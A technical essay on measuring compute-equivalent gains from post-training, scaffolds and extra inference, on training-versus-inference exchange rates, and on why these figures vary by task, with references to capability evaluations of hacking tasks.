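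Some of the techniques that matter most for elicitation have no CEG. If a task requires running code or browsing the web, a bare model can't do it at any level of training compute, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimate for most agent scaffolds. They made an exception for LATS because one of its tests was a set of short programming problems that a bare model can also attempt. For other scaffolds, they suggest comparing one scaffold with another. An evaluator could treat a simple public scaffold as the plain condition, as long as everyone uses the same one.

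Elicitation teams usually combine several techniques, and it is tempting to multiply their CEGs. Under the log-linear formula, that is correct only if the gains in points add up:

10^(d₁/b) × 10^(d₂/b) = 10^((d₁ + d₂)/b)

The gains from separate techniques often don't add up. If two techniques each raise a score from 60% to 85%, they can't raise it to 110% together. They may also fix the same errors. Adding six techniques to an AlphaCode model one at a time raised its rate of solved problems from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two techniques supplied nearly all of the gain, and three lowered the score slightly when added.

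Davidson and colleagues also suspect that returns diminish as techniques are combined, because multiplying many CEGs would soon give absurdly high numbers. They had too little data to test this. Their largest headline figure, a CEG above 3,900 for InstructGPT, multiplies a gain of 30 from fine-tuning by a gain of 130 from training on human preferences. The largest plain model in the comparison had 175 billion parameters, so the 30-fold gain must come from a model about 30 times smaller. The multiplication assumes that the largest model would gain as much from fine-tuning.

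The same assumption appears in broader estimates of AI progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute from pretraining grows more than tenfold a year. It multiplies this by 3 for post-training enhancements, based on an informal estimate from Anthropic, and concludes that models improve as if training compute grew more than 30-fold a year. This is a reasonable rough calculation, but if better-pretrained models gain less from post-training, the true figure is lower.

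### After reinforcement learning grew

The survey's techniques date mostly from 2022 and 2023, when post-training was a small addition to a finished model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Developers then found ways to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reinforcement learning compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months.

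According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding-tool company Cursor disclosed that it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

The survey's figure of "under 1%" still applies to a team that fine-tunes a model to use a tool, but no longer to the post-training that leading developers do. One percent of 10^25 FLOP costs about $190,000 at the October transaction price, and many of the survey's techniques needed a tenth of that or less. Reinforcement learning that used as much compute as the pretraining run would cost about $19 million, which few outside evaluators or misusers could pay. Lambert (2026) similarly argues in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming as inaccessible to researchers as pretraining became in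 early 2023.

Some of the early gains may not recur. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers could scale up reinforcement learning so fast only because they started from a very low base, and that equally large increases will soon be impractical. Epoch AI replies that the data are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3.

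Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say what the plain model is. It could be the base model after pretraining or the model that the developer released. If it is the released model, C should include the compute for reinforcement learning, and C′ depends on how a developer would divide a larger budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested this division on small models. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Scaling up both stages in proportion would therefore not be compute-optimal, and the definition of the CEG requires compute-optimal training.

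Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* is the most direct recent estimate. It treats GPT-4o as the plain model and reasoning training as the enhancement. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute, finds the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divides that by GPT-4o's compute to get the CEG. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1's CEG was about 9. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave a central estimate of about 10, with a range of 1 to 100.

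The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on, so the gain was large relative to the extra training compute. About half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from letting the models think for longer when they answer.

Epoch AI stresses how uncertain these figures are. OpenAI hasn't said which base model each reasoning model came from, and o3 may have come from GPT-4.1. Newer GPT models also benefit from better pretraining methods, and the curve doesn't separate that improvement from the effect of compute. It therefore overstates the effect of compute, so the estimated CEG may be too low.

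Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on December 4, 2026 that give another way to make the estimate. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, whose losses were also about equal, and attributes much of the 22-point difference to reinforcement learning.

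If the 10-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 came entirely from extra pretraining, it gives the slope for the log-linear formula. OpenAI hasn't published the compute for either model. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4o, o1 has a CEG of 10^(15.5/10), or about 35, and o3 has a CEG of about 160. If it used five times as much, the CEGs are about 12 and 34. The range is wide because the calculation depends on a single pair of plain models, both of which also had post-training.

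Pretraining loss is a limited baseline, even though it is the same kind of number for every model. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it can't reflect the gains from that stage. Compute is hard to use for a different reason, which is that developers rarely publish how much of it they use after pretraining. Epoch AI gives this lack of data as the reason that existing estimates of progress in AI software don't fully include post-training.

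The performance of plain models is itself changing quickly. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The losses alone don't show how much of the change came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

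A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) goes out of date as training methods improve. Suppose an enhancement had a CEG of 9 in 2025, and better methods now let developers reach any given score with a third of the compute. A plain model trained with the new methods would need only three times the original model's compute to match the enhanced one, so the enhancement's CEG measured against the new model is 3. Evaluators who report a CEG should therefore name the plain models they used and say when developers trained them.

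## Trading inference spending for training compute

Some techniques in the 2023 survey raise a model's score mainly by using more inference. Comparing the extra inference with the CEG shows how much inference is needed to replace a given amount of training.

### A curve of equal performance

Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 60% on a test when it uses 100,000 tokens per task, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs 3.2 million tokens per task to reach the same score. On a graph of training compute against tokens per task, both models lie on a curve of equal performance, which shows the combinations of training compute and tokens that give a score of 60%.

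The exchange rate is the slope of this curve, ignoring its sign, when both axes are logarithmic:

exchange rate = log₁₀(inference multiplied by) / log₁₀(training divided by)

The smaller model uses 32 times the tokens and a tenth of the training compute, so the rate is about 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training compute saved. At a rate of 1, cutting training compute tenfold takes 10 times the inference, and at a rate of 2, it takes 100 times. The lower the rate, the less extra inference is needed to make up for reduced training compute.

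The rate is lower if the evaluator counts inference in FLOP instead of tokens, because a smaller model does less arithmetic per token. Under the standard formula for efficient training, parameter count grows with roughly the square root of training compute, so the smaller model would have about a third of the larger one's parameters. Its 32 times as many tokens would then take only ten times as much arithmetic, for a rate of 1. The rates below are in tokens unless otherwise stated.

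*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) plots such curves from checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-2-32B, saved at different stages of training. The researchers added the word "Wait" to the model's answers to make it keep thinking. Checkpoints with more training solved the same number of math problems with less generated text. Because every checkpoint has the same number of parameters, the rate is the same whether inference is measured in tokens or in FLOP.

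### Three cases from the 2023 survey

| Technique | Inference multiplied by | CEG | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode with more samples | 1,000 | above 100 | below 1.5 |
| Chain of thought with PaLM | up to 10 | about 9 | about 1 |
| LATS on a programming test | about 80 | above 10 | below 1.9 |

AlphaCode generates thousands of candidate programs for a problem, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and submits ten of the rest. Davidson and colleagues compared two versions, one with about 300 million parameters that generated a million programs per problem and one with about 9 billion parameters that generated 1,000. The small version did better, although the large one had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. Each program from the large version took about 31 times as many FLOP, so the small version used only about 33 times as much inference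 compute in total. Matching the large version would therefore take less than about 0.75 orders of magnitude of extra inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute saved.

On several tests, chain of thought (asking the model to reason step by step) improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. The reasoning was up to ten times as long as the answer, but the smaller model does about a ninth of the arithmetic per token, so it used roughly as much inference compute as the larger model did without chain of thought. The saving in training compute therefore required almost no extra inference compute. In newer models, chain of thought gave a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of only 1.2 to 2. For those models, the same tenfold increase in inference compute implies a rate of 3 to 13 orders of magnitude of inference compute per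 order of magnitude of training compute saved.

LATS considers five candidates at each of up to eight steps and calls the model twice per candidate, for a maximum of 80 calls. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat plain GPT-4, which Davidson and colleagues assume took ten times as much training compute. They also estimate a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 400 for LATS on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, but they had only two data points for the effect of training compute.

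### Where each technique stops helping

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how far several techniques can stretch the trade-off. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates, which are in compute, not tokens. The table below converts them from powers of ten:

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute | Effect of using larger models |
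|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16× | 5× | None |
| Tree search, as in game-playing systems | 40× | 40× | Trade-off disappears as play nears perfection |
| Pruning (removing parameters) | about 10× | about 10× | Range widens slightly |
| Repeated sampling, cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | Range widens |
| Repeated sampling, expensive to check | 10× | 28× | None |

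Repeated sampling has by far the longest range when answers are easy to check, as when a program must pass automatic tests. It also has the highest exchange rate in the table, at 2. When answers are hard to check, repeated sampling can replace only a tenfold increase in training compute. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, in which extra inference beats extra training if the system can judge its own answers well and the task is easy enough.

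Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that each technique can cut training or inference compute by a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Other writers simplify this in different ways. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a rate of exactly one order of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training, so doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* says ten times the inference is often worth 3 to 10 times the pretraining, a rate between 1 and 2.

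### Measurements on newer models

MIRI published a newer estimate in August 2026, based on the best-scoring models at each level of training compute and token use. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 powers of ten, but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, or about 1.2 powers of ten more tokens for a tenfold reduction in training compute. On a test of reasoning about long documents, the same rate was about 1 between models in the next two lower bands of training compute. The groups contain models from different developers and dates, so better training methods may explain part of the difference.

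In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison by fine-tuning models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on answers from the same teacher model, with or without its reasoning. On open-ended math questions, a 3-billion-parameter model that reasoned scored 55.4, compared with 53.6 for a 14-billion-parameter model that answered directly. However, reasoning made answers 7 to 15 times as long. At equal compute, larger models that answered directly usually did at least as well, and reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks.

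Their training figures appear to cover only fine-tuning. On one group of tests, they report that a 7-billion-parameter direct model used a fifth as much training compute as a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model, which would make no sense if they had counted pretraining. Including pretraining would make the small reasoning models look better.

The exchange rate also depends on whether the developer planned for long inference. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) jointly optimized model size, amount of training text and number of attempts. With a fixed inference budget, a model a tenth of the size can make ten times as many attempts, so the best choice was a much smaller model trained on much more text than the standard formula recommends. Their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and they counted a task as solved if any attempt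 was correct, which assumes that somebody can recognize the correct one. If the result holds for larger models, the "compute-optimal" training that the definition of the CEG requires depends on the inference budget, so the evaluator has to specify one.

*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of this kind of evidence, warns that one such comparison "is not a conversion factor between parameters and inference computation". The result depends on the tasks, the available models and how the researchers count FLOP.

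### What gamma implies

Cunningham and colleagues include the trade-off in their model of AI research. They measure the work done by AI researchers as

effective AI labor = C^γ × K

Here K is inference compute and C is the model's capability, whereas C in the CEG formula is training compute. The exponent γ (gamma) determines how much extra inference a better model is worth. C is defined as e^ECI, where ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. One more ECI point is therefore worth multiplying inference compute by e^γ, which is a 16% increase if γ is 0.15 and a 35% increase if γ is 0.3.

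They estimate that C grows in proportion to T^6.5, where T is training compute. Substituting this into the formula gives

effective AI labor ∝ T^(6.5γ) × K

If T falls tenfold, K must rise by a factor of 10^(6.5γ) to keep effective labor the same. The exchange rate in compute is therefore 6.5γ orders of magnitude of K per order of magnitude of T.

Cunningham and colleagues give a range of 0.15 to 0.3 for γ, which implies an exchange rate between about 1 and 2. This matches the earlier estimates but doesn't confirm them, because the range for γ comes from Villalobos and Atkinson's work. They also note that the estimate is out of date and combines two studies with different tasks and generations of models. MIRI's rate of 1.2 in tokens would give a γ of 0.18. Converting it to compute with the square-root rule would lower the rate to about 0.7 and γ to about 0.1, but one test isn't enough to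 settle the value.

The formula also sets no limit on how far extra inference can make up for a weaker model. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the formula implies that Sonnet could do the same amount of research with 11 to 120 times as much inference. That might be true of many small, routine experiments, but not of a problem that Sonnet can't solve at all.

### How many tasks before training is cheaper

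If the larger model takes ΔT more training compute, which the developer pays for once, and the smaller model uses d more inference compute per task, the two routes cost the same when the number of tasks is

n* = ΔT / d

With fewer tasks, it is cheaper to run the smaller model for longer. With more, it is cheaper to train the larger model.

Suppose the models in the opening example have 95 billion and 300 billion parameters, and each token takes two operations per parameter:

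| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Tokens per task | 3.2 million | 100,000 |
| Inference compute per task | 6.1 × 10^17 FLOP | 0.6 × 10^17 FLOP |

The larger model takes 9 × 10^24 more FLOP to train and saves 5.5 × 10^17 FLOP on each task, so it breaks even after about 16 million tasks. A service that handles ten million tasks a day would reach that point within two days.

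The 4,000 runs in the $121,000 example are far below that. Running the smaller model for longer would add 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost about $4,200 at the October 2026 transaction price for H100s, while the extra training would cost about $17 million. If the team instead paid $20 per million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol's list price for output, its 4,000 runs would cost $256,000, or 1.5% of the price of the extra training.

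This conclusion hardly depends on the exact exchange rate. The break-even point is about 69 million tasks at a rate of 1 and about 5 million at a rate of 2, while a capability test usually involves thousands of runs and an attacker may need only one success. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same advice for any small number of high-stakes queries.

Companies with many users have the opposite incentive. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) considers a developer that expects to generate two trillion tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text until it performs as well would reduce total compute by 17%. Epoch AI shows that, if x is the exchange rate between training and inference compute, total compute is lowest when training receives a share of x/(1 + x). At a rate of 1, that share is half, so a company using 1 unit on training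 and 100 on inference could use 10 on each and get the same performance with a fifth of the compute. A released model may therefore be designed to run on little compute, and it may perform much worse at its ordinary settings than it could with a large budget.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model*, tested the trade-off on competition mathematics. They compared a model with one about 14 times larger and let the smaller model spend the compute it had saved on longer inference. If M is the ratio of the models' sizes and R is the number of inference tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens, the smaller model can multiply its inference by

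M + 3(M − 1)/R

When M is 14, the smaller model gets about 258 times as much inference if R is 0.16, but only about 16 times as much if R is 22. The smaller model generally did better on easy questions or when R was low, and the larger one did better on hard questions or when R was high.

For a test with 4,000 runs of 100,000 tokens each, R would be about 0.0002 and the smaller model could use about 170,000 times as much inference. Almost no model can make good use of that much inference, so the smaller model's score will stop rising long before the trade becomes too expensive.

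### When no budget is enough

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that post-training can't bring out an ability that a model never acquired in pretraining. If the same is true of inference, the curve of equal performance ends at some amount of training compute. Below that amount, no amount of inference spending can bring the model to that level of performance, so there is no exchange rate between inference spending and training compute.

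There is good evidence that the gains from extra inference eventually stop. Snell and colleagues sorted questions into five groups by how often their model succeeded in 2,048 attempts, and extra inference helped very little on the hardest group. MIRI found that scores leveled off in every period it studied. *GIM* (2026) also found diminishing returns. Going from low to medium thinking raised models' estimated ability at spatial and intuitive tasks by 0.42 on its scale, but going from medium to high added only about 0.12.

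It is much harder to show that a particular ability is absent. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance that an attempt succeeds is exactly zero, more attempts won't help. But if it is 1 in 100,000, an evaluator who makes 4,000 attempts has a 96% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 69,000 attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. At $10 a run, that would cost the attacker about $690,000. The attacker also needs a cheap way to recognize success, which is easier to find for breaking into a computer than for designing a pathogen.

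A zero can also come from stopping each attempt too early, as AISI's results on The Last Ones show. Tools can move the end of the curve too, because a model with a search engine can look up facts it didn't learn in pretraining.

The objection is correct about some tasks, but a failed test rarely proves that a task is one of them. The exchange rate is meaningful only for scores that both models reach. If the smaller model never reaches the larger one's score, the evaluator should report the smaller model's best score and the budget at which it stopped improving, and not extend the curve with a formula such as C^γ × K.

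## Why conversion rates differ from task to task

The conversion rate for a technique can differ greatly from one test to another. Davidson and colleagues found that several techniques had a large compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on one test and almost none on another, although the development cost was the same for both.

Fine-tuning Toolformer to use tools would cost about $19 at the October 2026 transaction price for H100s, not counting labor or preparing the training examples. *Toolformer* reports that the model needed only a handful of demonstrations of each tool. On tests of factual knowledge, math and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much training compute. On question answering, it beat a version of OPT that took about 7 times as much. It did not improve significantly on translation, although it could call a translator.

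RETRO fine-tunes a pretrained model to use passages that a search system retrieves from a large database. The fine-tuning takes less than 3.3% of pretraining compute, and running the model takes less than 10% more compute. On Wikitext103, a test of predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, every model with RETRO beat every model without it, including one 43 times as large. On two other tests, RETRO made almost no difference.

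| Technique | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of pretraining | Lowest CEG | Middle | Highest CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | about 0.1% | about 1 (translation) | above 7 (question answering) | above 20 (facts, math, dates) |
| RETRO | below 3.3% | about 1 (Curation Corpus, LAMBADA) | 8 to 17 (web text) | above 43 (Wikitext103) |
| Minerva | about 10% | about 5 (GSM8K, MMLU-STEM) | 67 (university science problems) | 1,700 (MATH) |
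| InstructGPT | about 0.31% | about 1 (many language tests) | above 130 (three tests) | above 3,900 (following instructions) |

All of Minerva's figures come from fitted lines, but a direct comparison supports the low ones. On GSM8K (school word problems) and MMLU-STEM (science and math questions), the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below a plain PaLM model trained with nine times as much compute, so its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on those tasks must be less than 9. InstructGPT's highest figure is based on how often human judges preferred its answers. InstructGPT was trained to optimize that same preference, so Davidson and colleagues call the figure overly optimistic.

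### A skill that only some tasks need

Some of this variation reflects real differences between tasks. A calculator helps mainly with arithmetic. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which a reader can usually guess from the passage itself, so RETRO's retrieved documents add little. Wikitext103 is a better match for retrieval, because a large database probably contains text on the same subjects as its articles.

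A newer example is *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests whether models can judge scientific ideas using a fixed collection of evidence. Giving models tools to search that evidence raised their accuracy on one family of questions from near zero to about two-thirds. The effect on the other families varied widely.

The technique adds more on some tests than on others, and if that were the only reason its CEG varied, the variation would be accurate. But the CEG also varies for reasons that have more to do with the plain models than with the technique.

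### When extra pretraining barely helps

If plain models hardly improve with more compute on a test, even a modest gain from a technique becomes an enormous CEG.

Suppose a technique raises a model's score by 10 points on each of four tests. The model took 10^24 FLOP to train, and the tests differ only in how much plain models gain from a tenfold increase in compute:

| Gain of plain models per tenfold compute | CEG of the technique | Compute a plain model would need to match it |
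|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3.2 | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10 points | 10 | 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 points | 100,000 | 10^29 FLOP |
| 1 point | 10 billion | 10^34 FLOP |

At October prices, 10^34 FLOP would cost about $19 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the world's yearly economic output. The technique is no more useful on the last test than on the first.

Small errors also change the CEG far more on flat tests. A one-point error in either direction in the 20-point figure still leaves the CEG between 3.0 and 3.4. The same error in the 2-point figure could put it anywhere from about 2,200 to 10 billion.

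Davidson and colleagues warn that their highest estimates may reflect tests like these. Minerva's CEG of 1,700 on MATH is a likely example, since a 67-fold increase in PaLM's compute helped less there than the fine-tuning did. Another likely example is TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception, so a model that has read more human writing won't necessarily do better. InstructGPT's CEG on TruthfulQA was above 130, and WebGPT's was above 220 when the model also generated several answers and submitted the best. The two techniques are quite different, so the test is probably responsible for both high figures.

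The baseline can even slope downward, as it did on a set of algebra questions called Aqua, the one test where the newer estimate for chain of thought was meaningless. The formula gave a CEG of 0.05, equivalent to cutting the model's training compute by 95%, even though chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

### When no plain model can do the task

Most agent scaffolds have no compute-equivalent gain (CEG), because a bare model can't do their tasks at any level of training compute. Davidson and colleagues' examples include a system that uses GPT-4 and laboratory equipment to plan and run chemical syntheses, and another that plays Minecraft.

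Comparing two scaffolds makes a ratio possible again, but its size depends on which one is the baseline. Suppose a new scaffold scores 35% on a hacking test, and a tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points with any scaffold. Against a public scaffold that scores 20%, the new one has a CEG of 10. Against an older one that scores 5%, it has a CEG of 100.

### What a larger budget buys on different tests

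The performance gained from extra inference also varies by task. AISI found that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on two software engineering tests, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. Raising the limit to 5 million improved performance by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. On HealthBench, every model had stopped improving within the usual token budget.

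The gain also depends on where the increase starts. McFadyen and colleagues, whose paper reports the experiments in detail, measured gains from the top of the usual range of budgets. The last column below converts each gain to points per tenfold increase in tokens:

| Test | Increase in tokens | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
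| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but that gain came from just 37% more tokens, and all six models were still improving at the limit. By rough estimates, the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens differs about 100-fold between tests. If a tenfold increase in training compute were worth 12 points on every test, matching that gain would take about ten times as many tokens on FrontierMath and about 100 orders of magnitude more tokens on HealthBench, a figure as meaningless as a CEG of 10 billion.

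AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. The results for Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation. The gain was 15.5 points when the software showed models whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when it didn't.

HealthBench's plateau also depends on how the tokens are used. McFadyen and colleagues found that a model given one run of 10 million tokens produced an above-median answer in about 50% of cases, while splitting the same tokens into ten runs produced at least one above-median answer in 78% of cases. A flat curve for long runs therefore doesn't show that inference compute has no value on the test, although a user would have to recognize the best answer to benefit from multiple runs, which is hard in medicine.

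Larger token budgets help a lot on hacking tasks. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. With 2.5 million tokens, the leading models had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled human about 2 hours. With 50 million, that length rose to about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since AISI reports elsewhere that the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Progress also looks faster at the larger budget, where AISI's trend line for the leading models over the past year was about 60% steeper.

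### Human time as a predictor of tokens

These results suggest that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI tested this on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking challenges, comparing the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any tested agent had used to solve the task. The two were related by a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. One way to write such a law is

tokens = k × h^α

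where h is the human time in hours, k is the number of tokens that a one-hour task needs, and α is the exponent.

If α were exactly 1, every hour of human work would correspond to k tokens, however long the task. The law would then provide the conversion rate between labor and compute that a dollar total takes from market prices. Human labor costs already scale this way. Ord notes that an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task.

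AISI's examples don't fit this version of the law, however. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week of work billions. Tokens rise faster than human time, so α would have to be above 1. The examples fit better if AISI's exponent applies the other way, with human time proportional to tokens raised to a power of 0.7 to 1.0, which puts α between 1 and about 1.4.

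The length of tasks that models can do grows less than proportionally with tokens. The 20-fold increase in AISI's budget lengthened the tasks that leading models could do about 7-fold, which implies that task length grows with tokens to the power of about 0.65. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's finding that GPT-5.3 Codex, at a 50% success rate, could do 3.1-hour hacking tasks with 2 million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with 10 million. That implies a power of about 0.76.

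The value of α matters most for long tasks. If a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens:

| α | 10-hour task | 100-hour task | Tokens per human hour on the 100-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 million | 25 million | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10 million | 100 million | 1 million |
| 1.4 | 25 million | 630 million | 6.3 million |

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising inference bills. Models are doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, and they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. If α were 1, task size would explain the whole increase, but if α were 1.4, an agent's cost relative to a person's would also rise as tasks got longer.

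For now, agents are so cheap that this hardly matters. In the $121,000 example, tokens cost about 64 cents per million on average, so 6.3 million tokens cost about $4, compared with $150 for an hour of an engineer's time. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a hacking run with a limit of 50 million tokens costs about $10 on average, with a maximum below $60. At $150 an hour, 14 hours of skilled work would cost $2,100.

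The law is a poor basis for a general rate, however. Its data include only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, out of many runs by up to 20 models, so a team with one model and a few attempts should expect to use more. The data also exclude tasks that no agent solved, which include some of the hardest ones.

Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' ratings of 500 programming tasks with the tokens agents used. The rank correlation was 0.32, so for two randomly chosen tasks, the one rated harder used more tokens only about two-thirds of the time. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. An estimate for hundreds of tasks might still be reasonable because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out, but an estimate for a single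 attack could be far off.

The law may not hold outside software and hacking, the only areas AISI tested. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on long tasks in ordinary computer programs. Agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, as the law predicts. But 44% of the tasks that people find easy were hard for agents, partly because agents had trouble perceiving and using the screen, which a token budget based on human time would not have fixed.

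The law is also hard to apply to elicitation because it compares an agent with a person who does the same task, while the labor in an elicitation budget goes into improving the agent. The engineer in the first section, for example, fixed truncated error messages and didn't do any hacking. The law would apply more directly if a model wrote the scaffold, because writing a scaffold is a software task. Even then, the estimate depends on how the work is divided. With α at 1.4, a 400-hour project would take about 4.4 billion tokens, but the same hours split into fifty eight-hour projects would take about 920 million.

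Finally, the rate changes as models improve. In four of six sets of tests in McFadyen and colleagues' data, newer models used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. A labor-compute rate therefore needs a date and the names of the models.

### A rate for each domain

One fix is to publish a separate rate for each domain, such as hacking, biology or software. This suits an evaluator concerned with a particular threat. For example, a search tool's CEG on biology questions is more useful for assessing a biological attacker than an average that includes translation.

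Using one conversion rate per domain works only if the tests within a domain roughly agree, and they often don't. GSM8K and MATH both test mathematics, but Minerva's compute-equivalent gain was about 5 on one and 1,700 on the other. Splitting mathematics into school and competition problems would separate those two, but narrower domains contain fewer tests, which makes each rate less certain. Some domains would have no rate because plain models can't do the tasks.

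The result is one conversion rate per domain. Combining these rates into a single figure requires deciding how much each domain matters, which can't be determined from the rates alone.

### A fixed basket of tasks

A basket of tests, with the tests and their weights chosen in advance, always gives a single conversion rate, much as a consumer price index tracks a fixed set of purchases. However, the method of averaging can change that rate greatly.

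Minerva's four CEGs in the table above (5, 5, 67 and 1,700) have an arithmetic mean of about 444. Their geometric mean, which suits ratios better, is about 41. Without the 1,700 for MATH, the geometric mean falls to about 12.

A better method is to average the scores before converting them. Suppose a technique adds 10 points on each of two tests, and a tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points on the first and 1 point on the second. The CEG is about 3.2 on the first test and 10 billion on the second, with a geometric mean of about 180,000. With the scores averaged first, the technique adds 10 points and a tenfold increase in compute adds 10.5, so the CEG is about 9. This method also works when no plain model can do some of the tasks, as long as plain models improve on the others.

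Averaging across tests can hide a dangerous improvement. Suppose a basket contains ten tests, and models without a given technique gain 10 points on each test for every tenfold increase in training compute. The technique adds 30 points on the hacking test and nothing on the other nine. The average gain is 3 points, so the basket's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is about 2, while the CEG on hacking alone is 1,000. An evaluator worried about hackers should not rely on the basket's CEG.

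Results are also hard to combine when tests score in different units, since a running time can't be averaged with a percentage. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) avoids this by using Elo ratings, which come from chess and rate players by who beats whom. It gives agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems from four sets of tests, and plots their ratings against the tokens used, for each set and for all four together. This puts very different problems on one scale, but the ratings still depend on which problems are included.

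### A full curve of score against budget

AISI and McFadyen and colleagues both recommend reporting the score at every budget instead of at one. This need not cost more than measuring a single score at the highest budget. McFadyen and colleagues record how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score, so one run with a limit of 10 million tokens also shows whether a limit of 1 million would have been enough. The scores inferred for smaller budgets are less reliable for agents that plan around their limits, because those agents might work differently if they knew their budget was small.

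A curve is also less sensitive to how evaluators count cached tokens, a choice that can reverse a comparison at a single budget. *When Agents Slow Down* counts cached tokens in full. It argues that the total and uncached counts grow in proportion on long runs, so a different convention would shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape.

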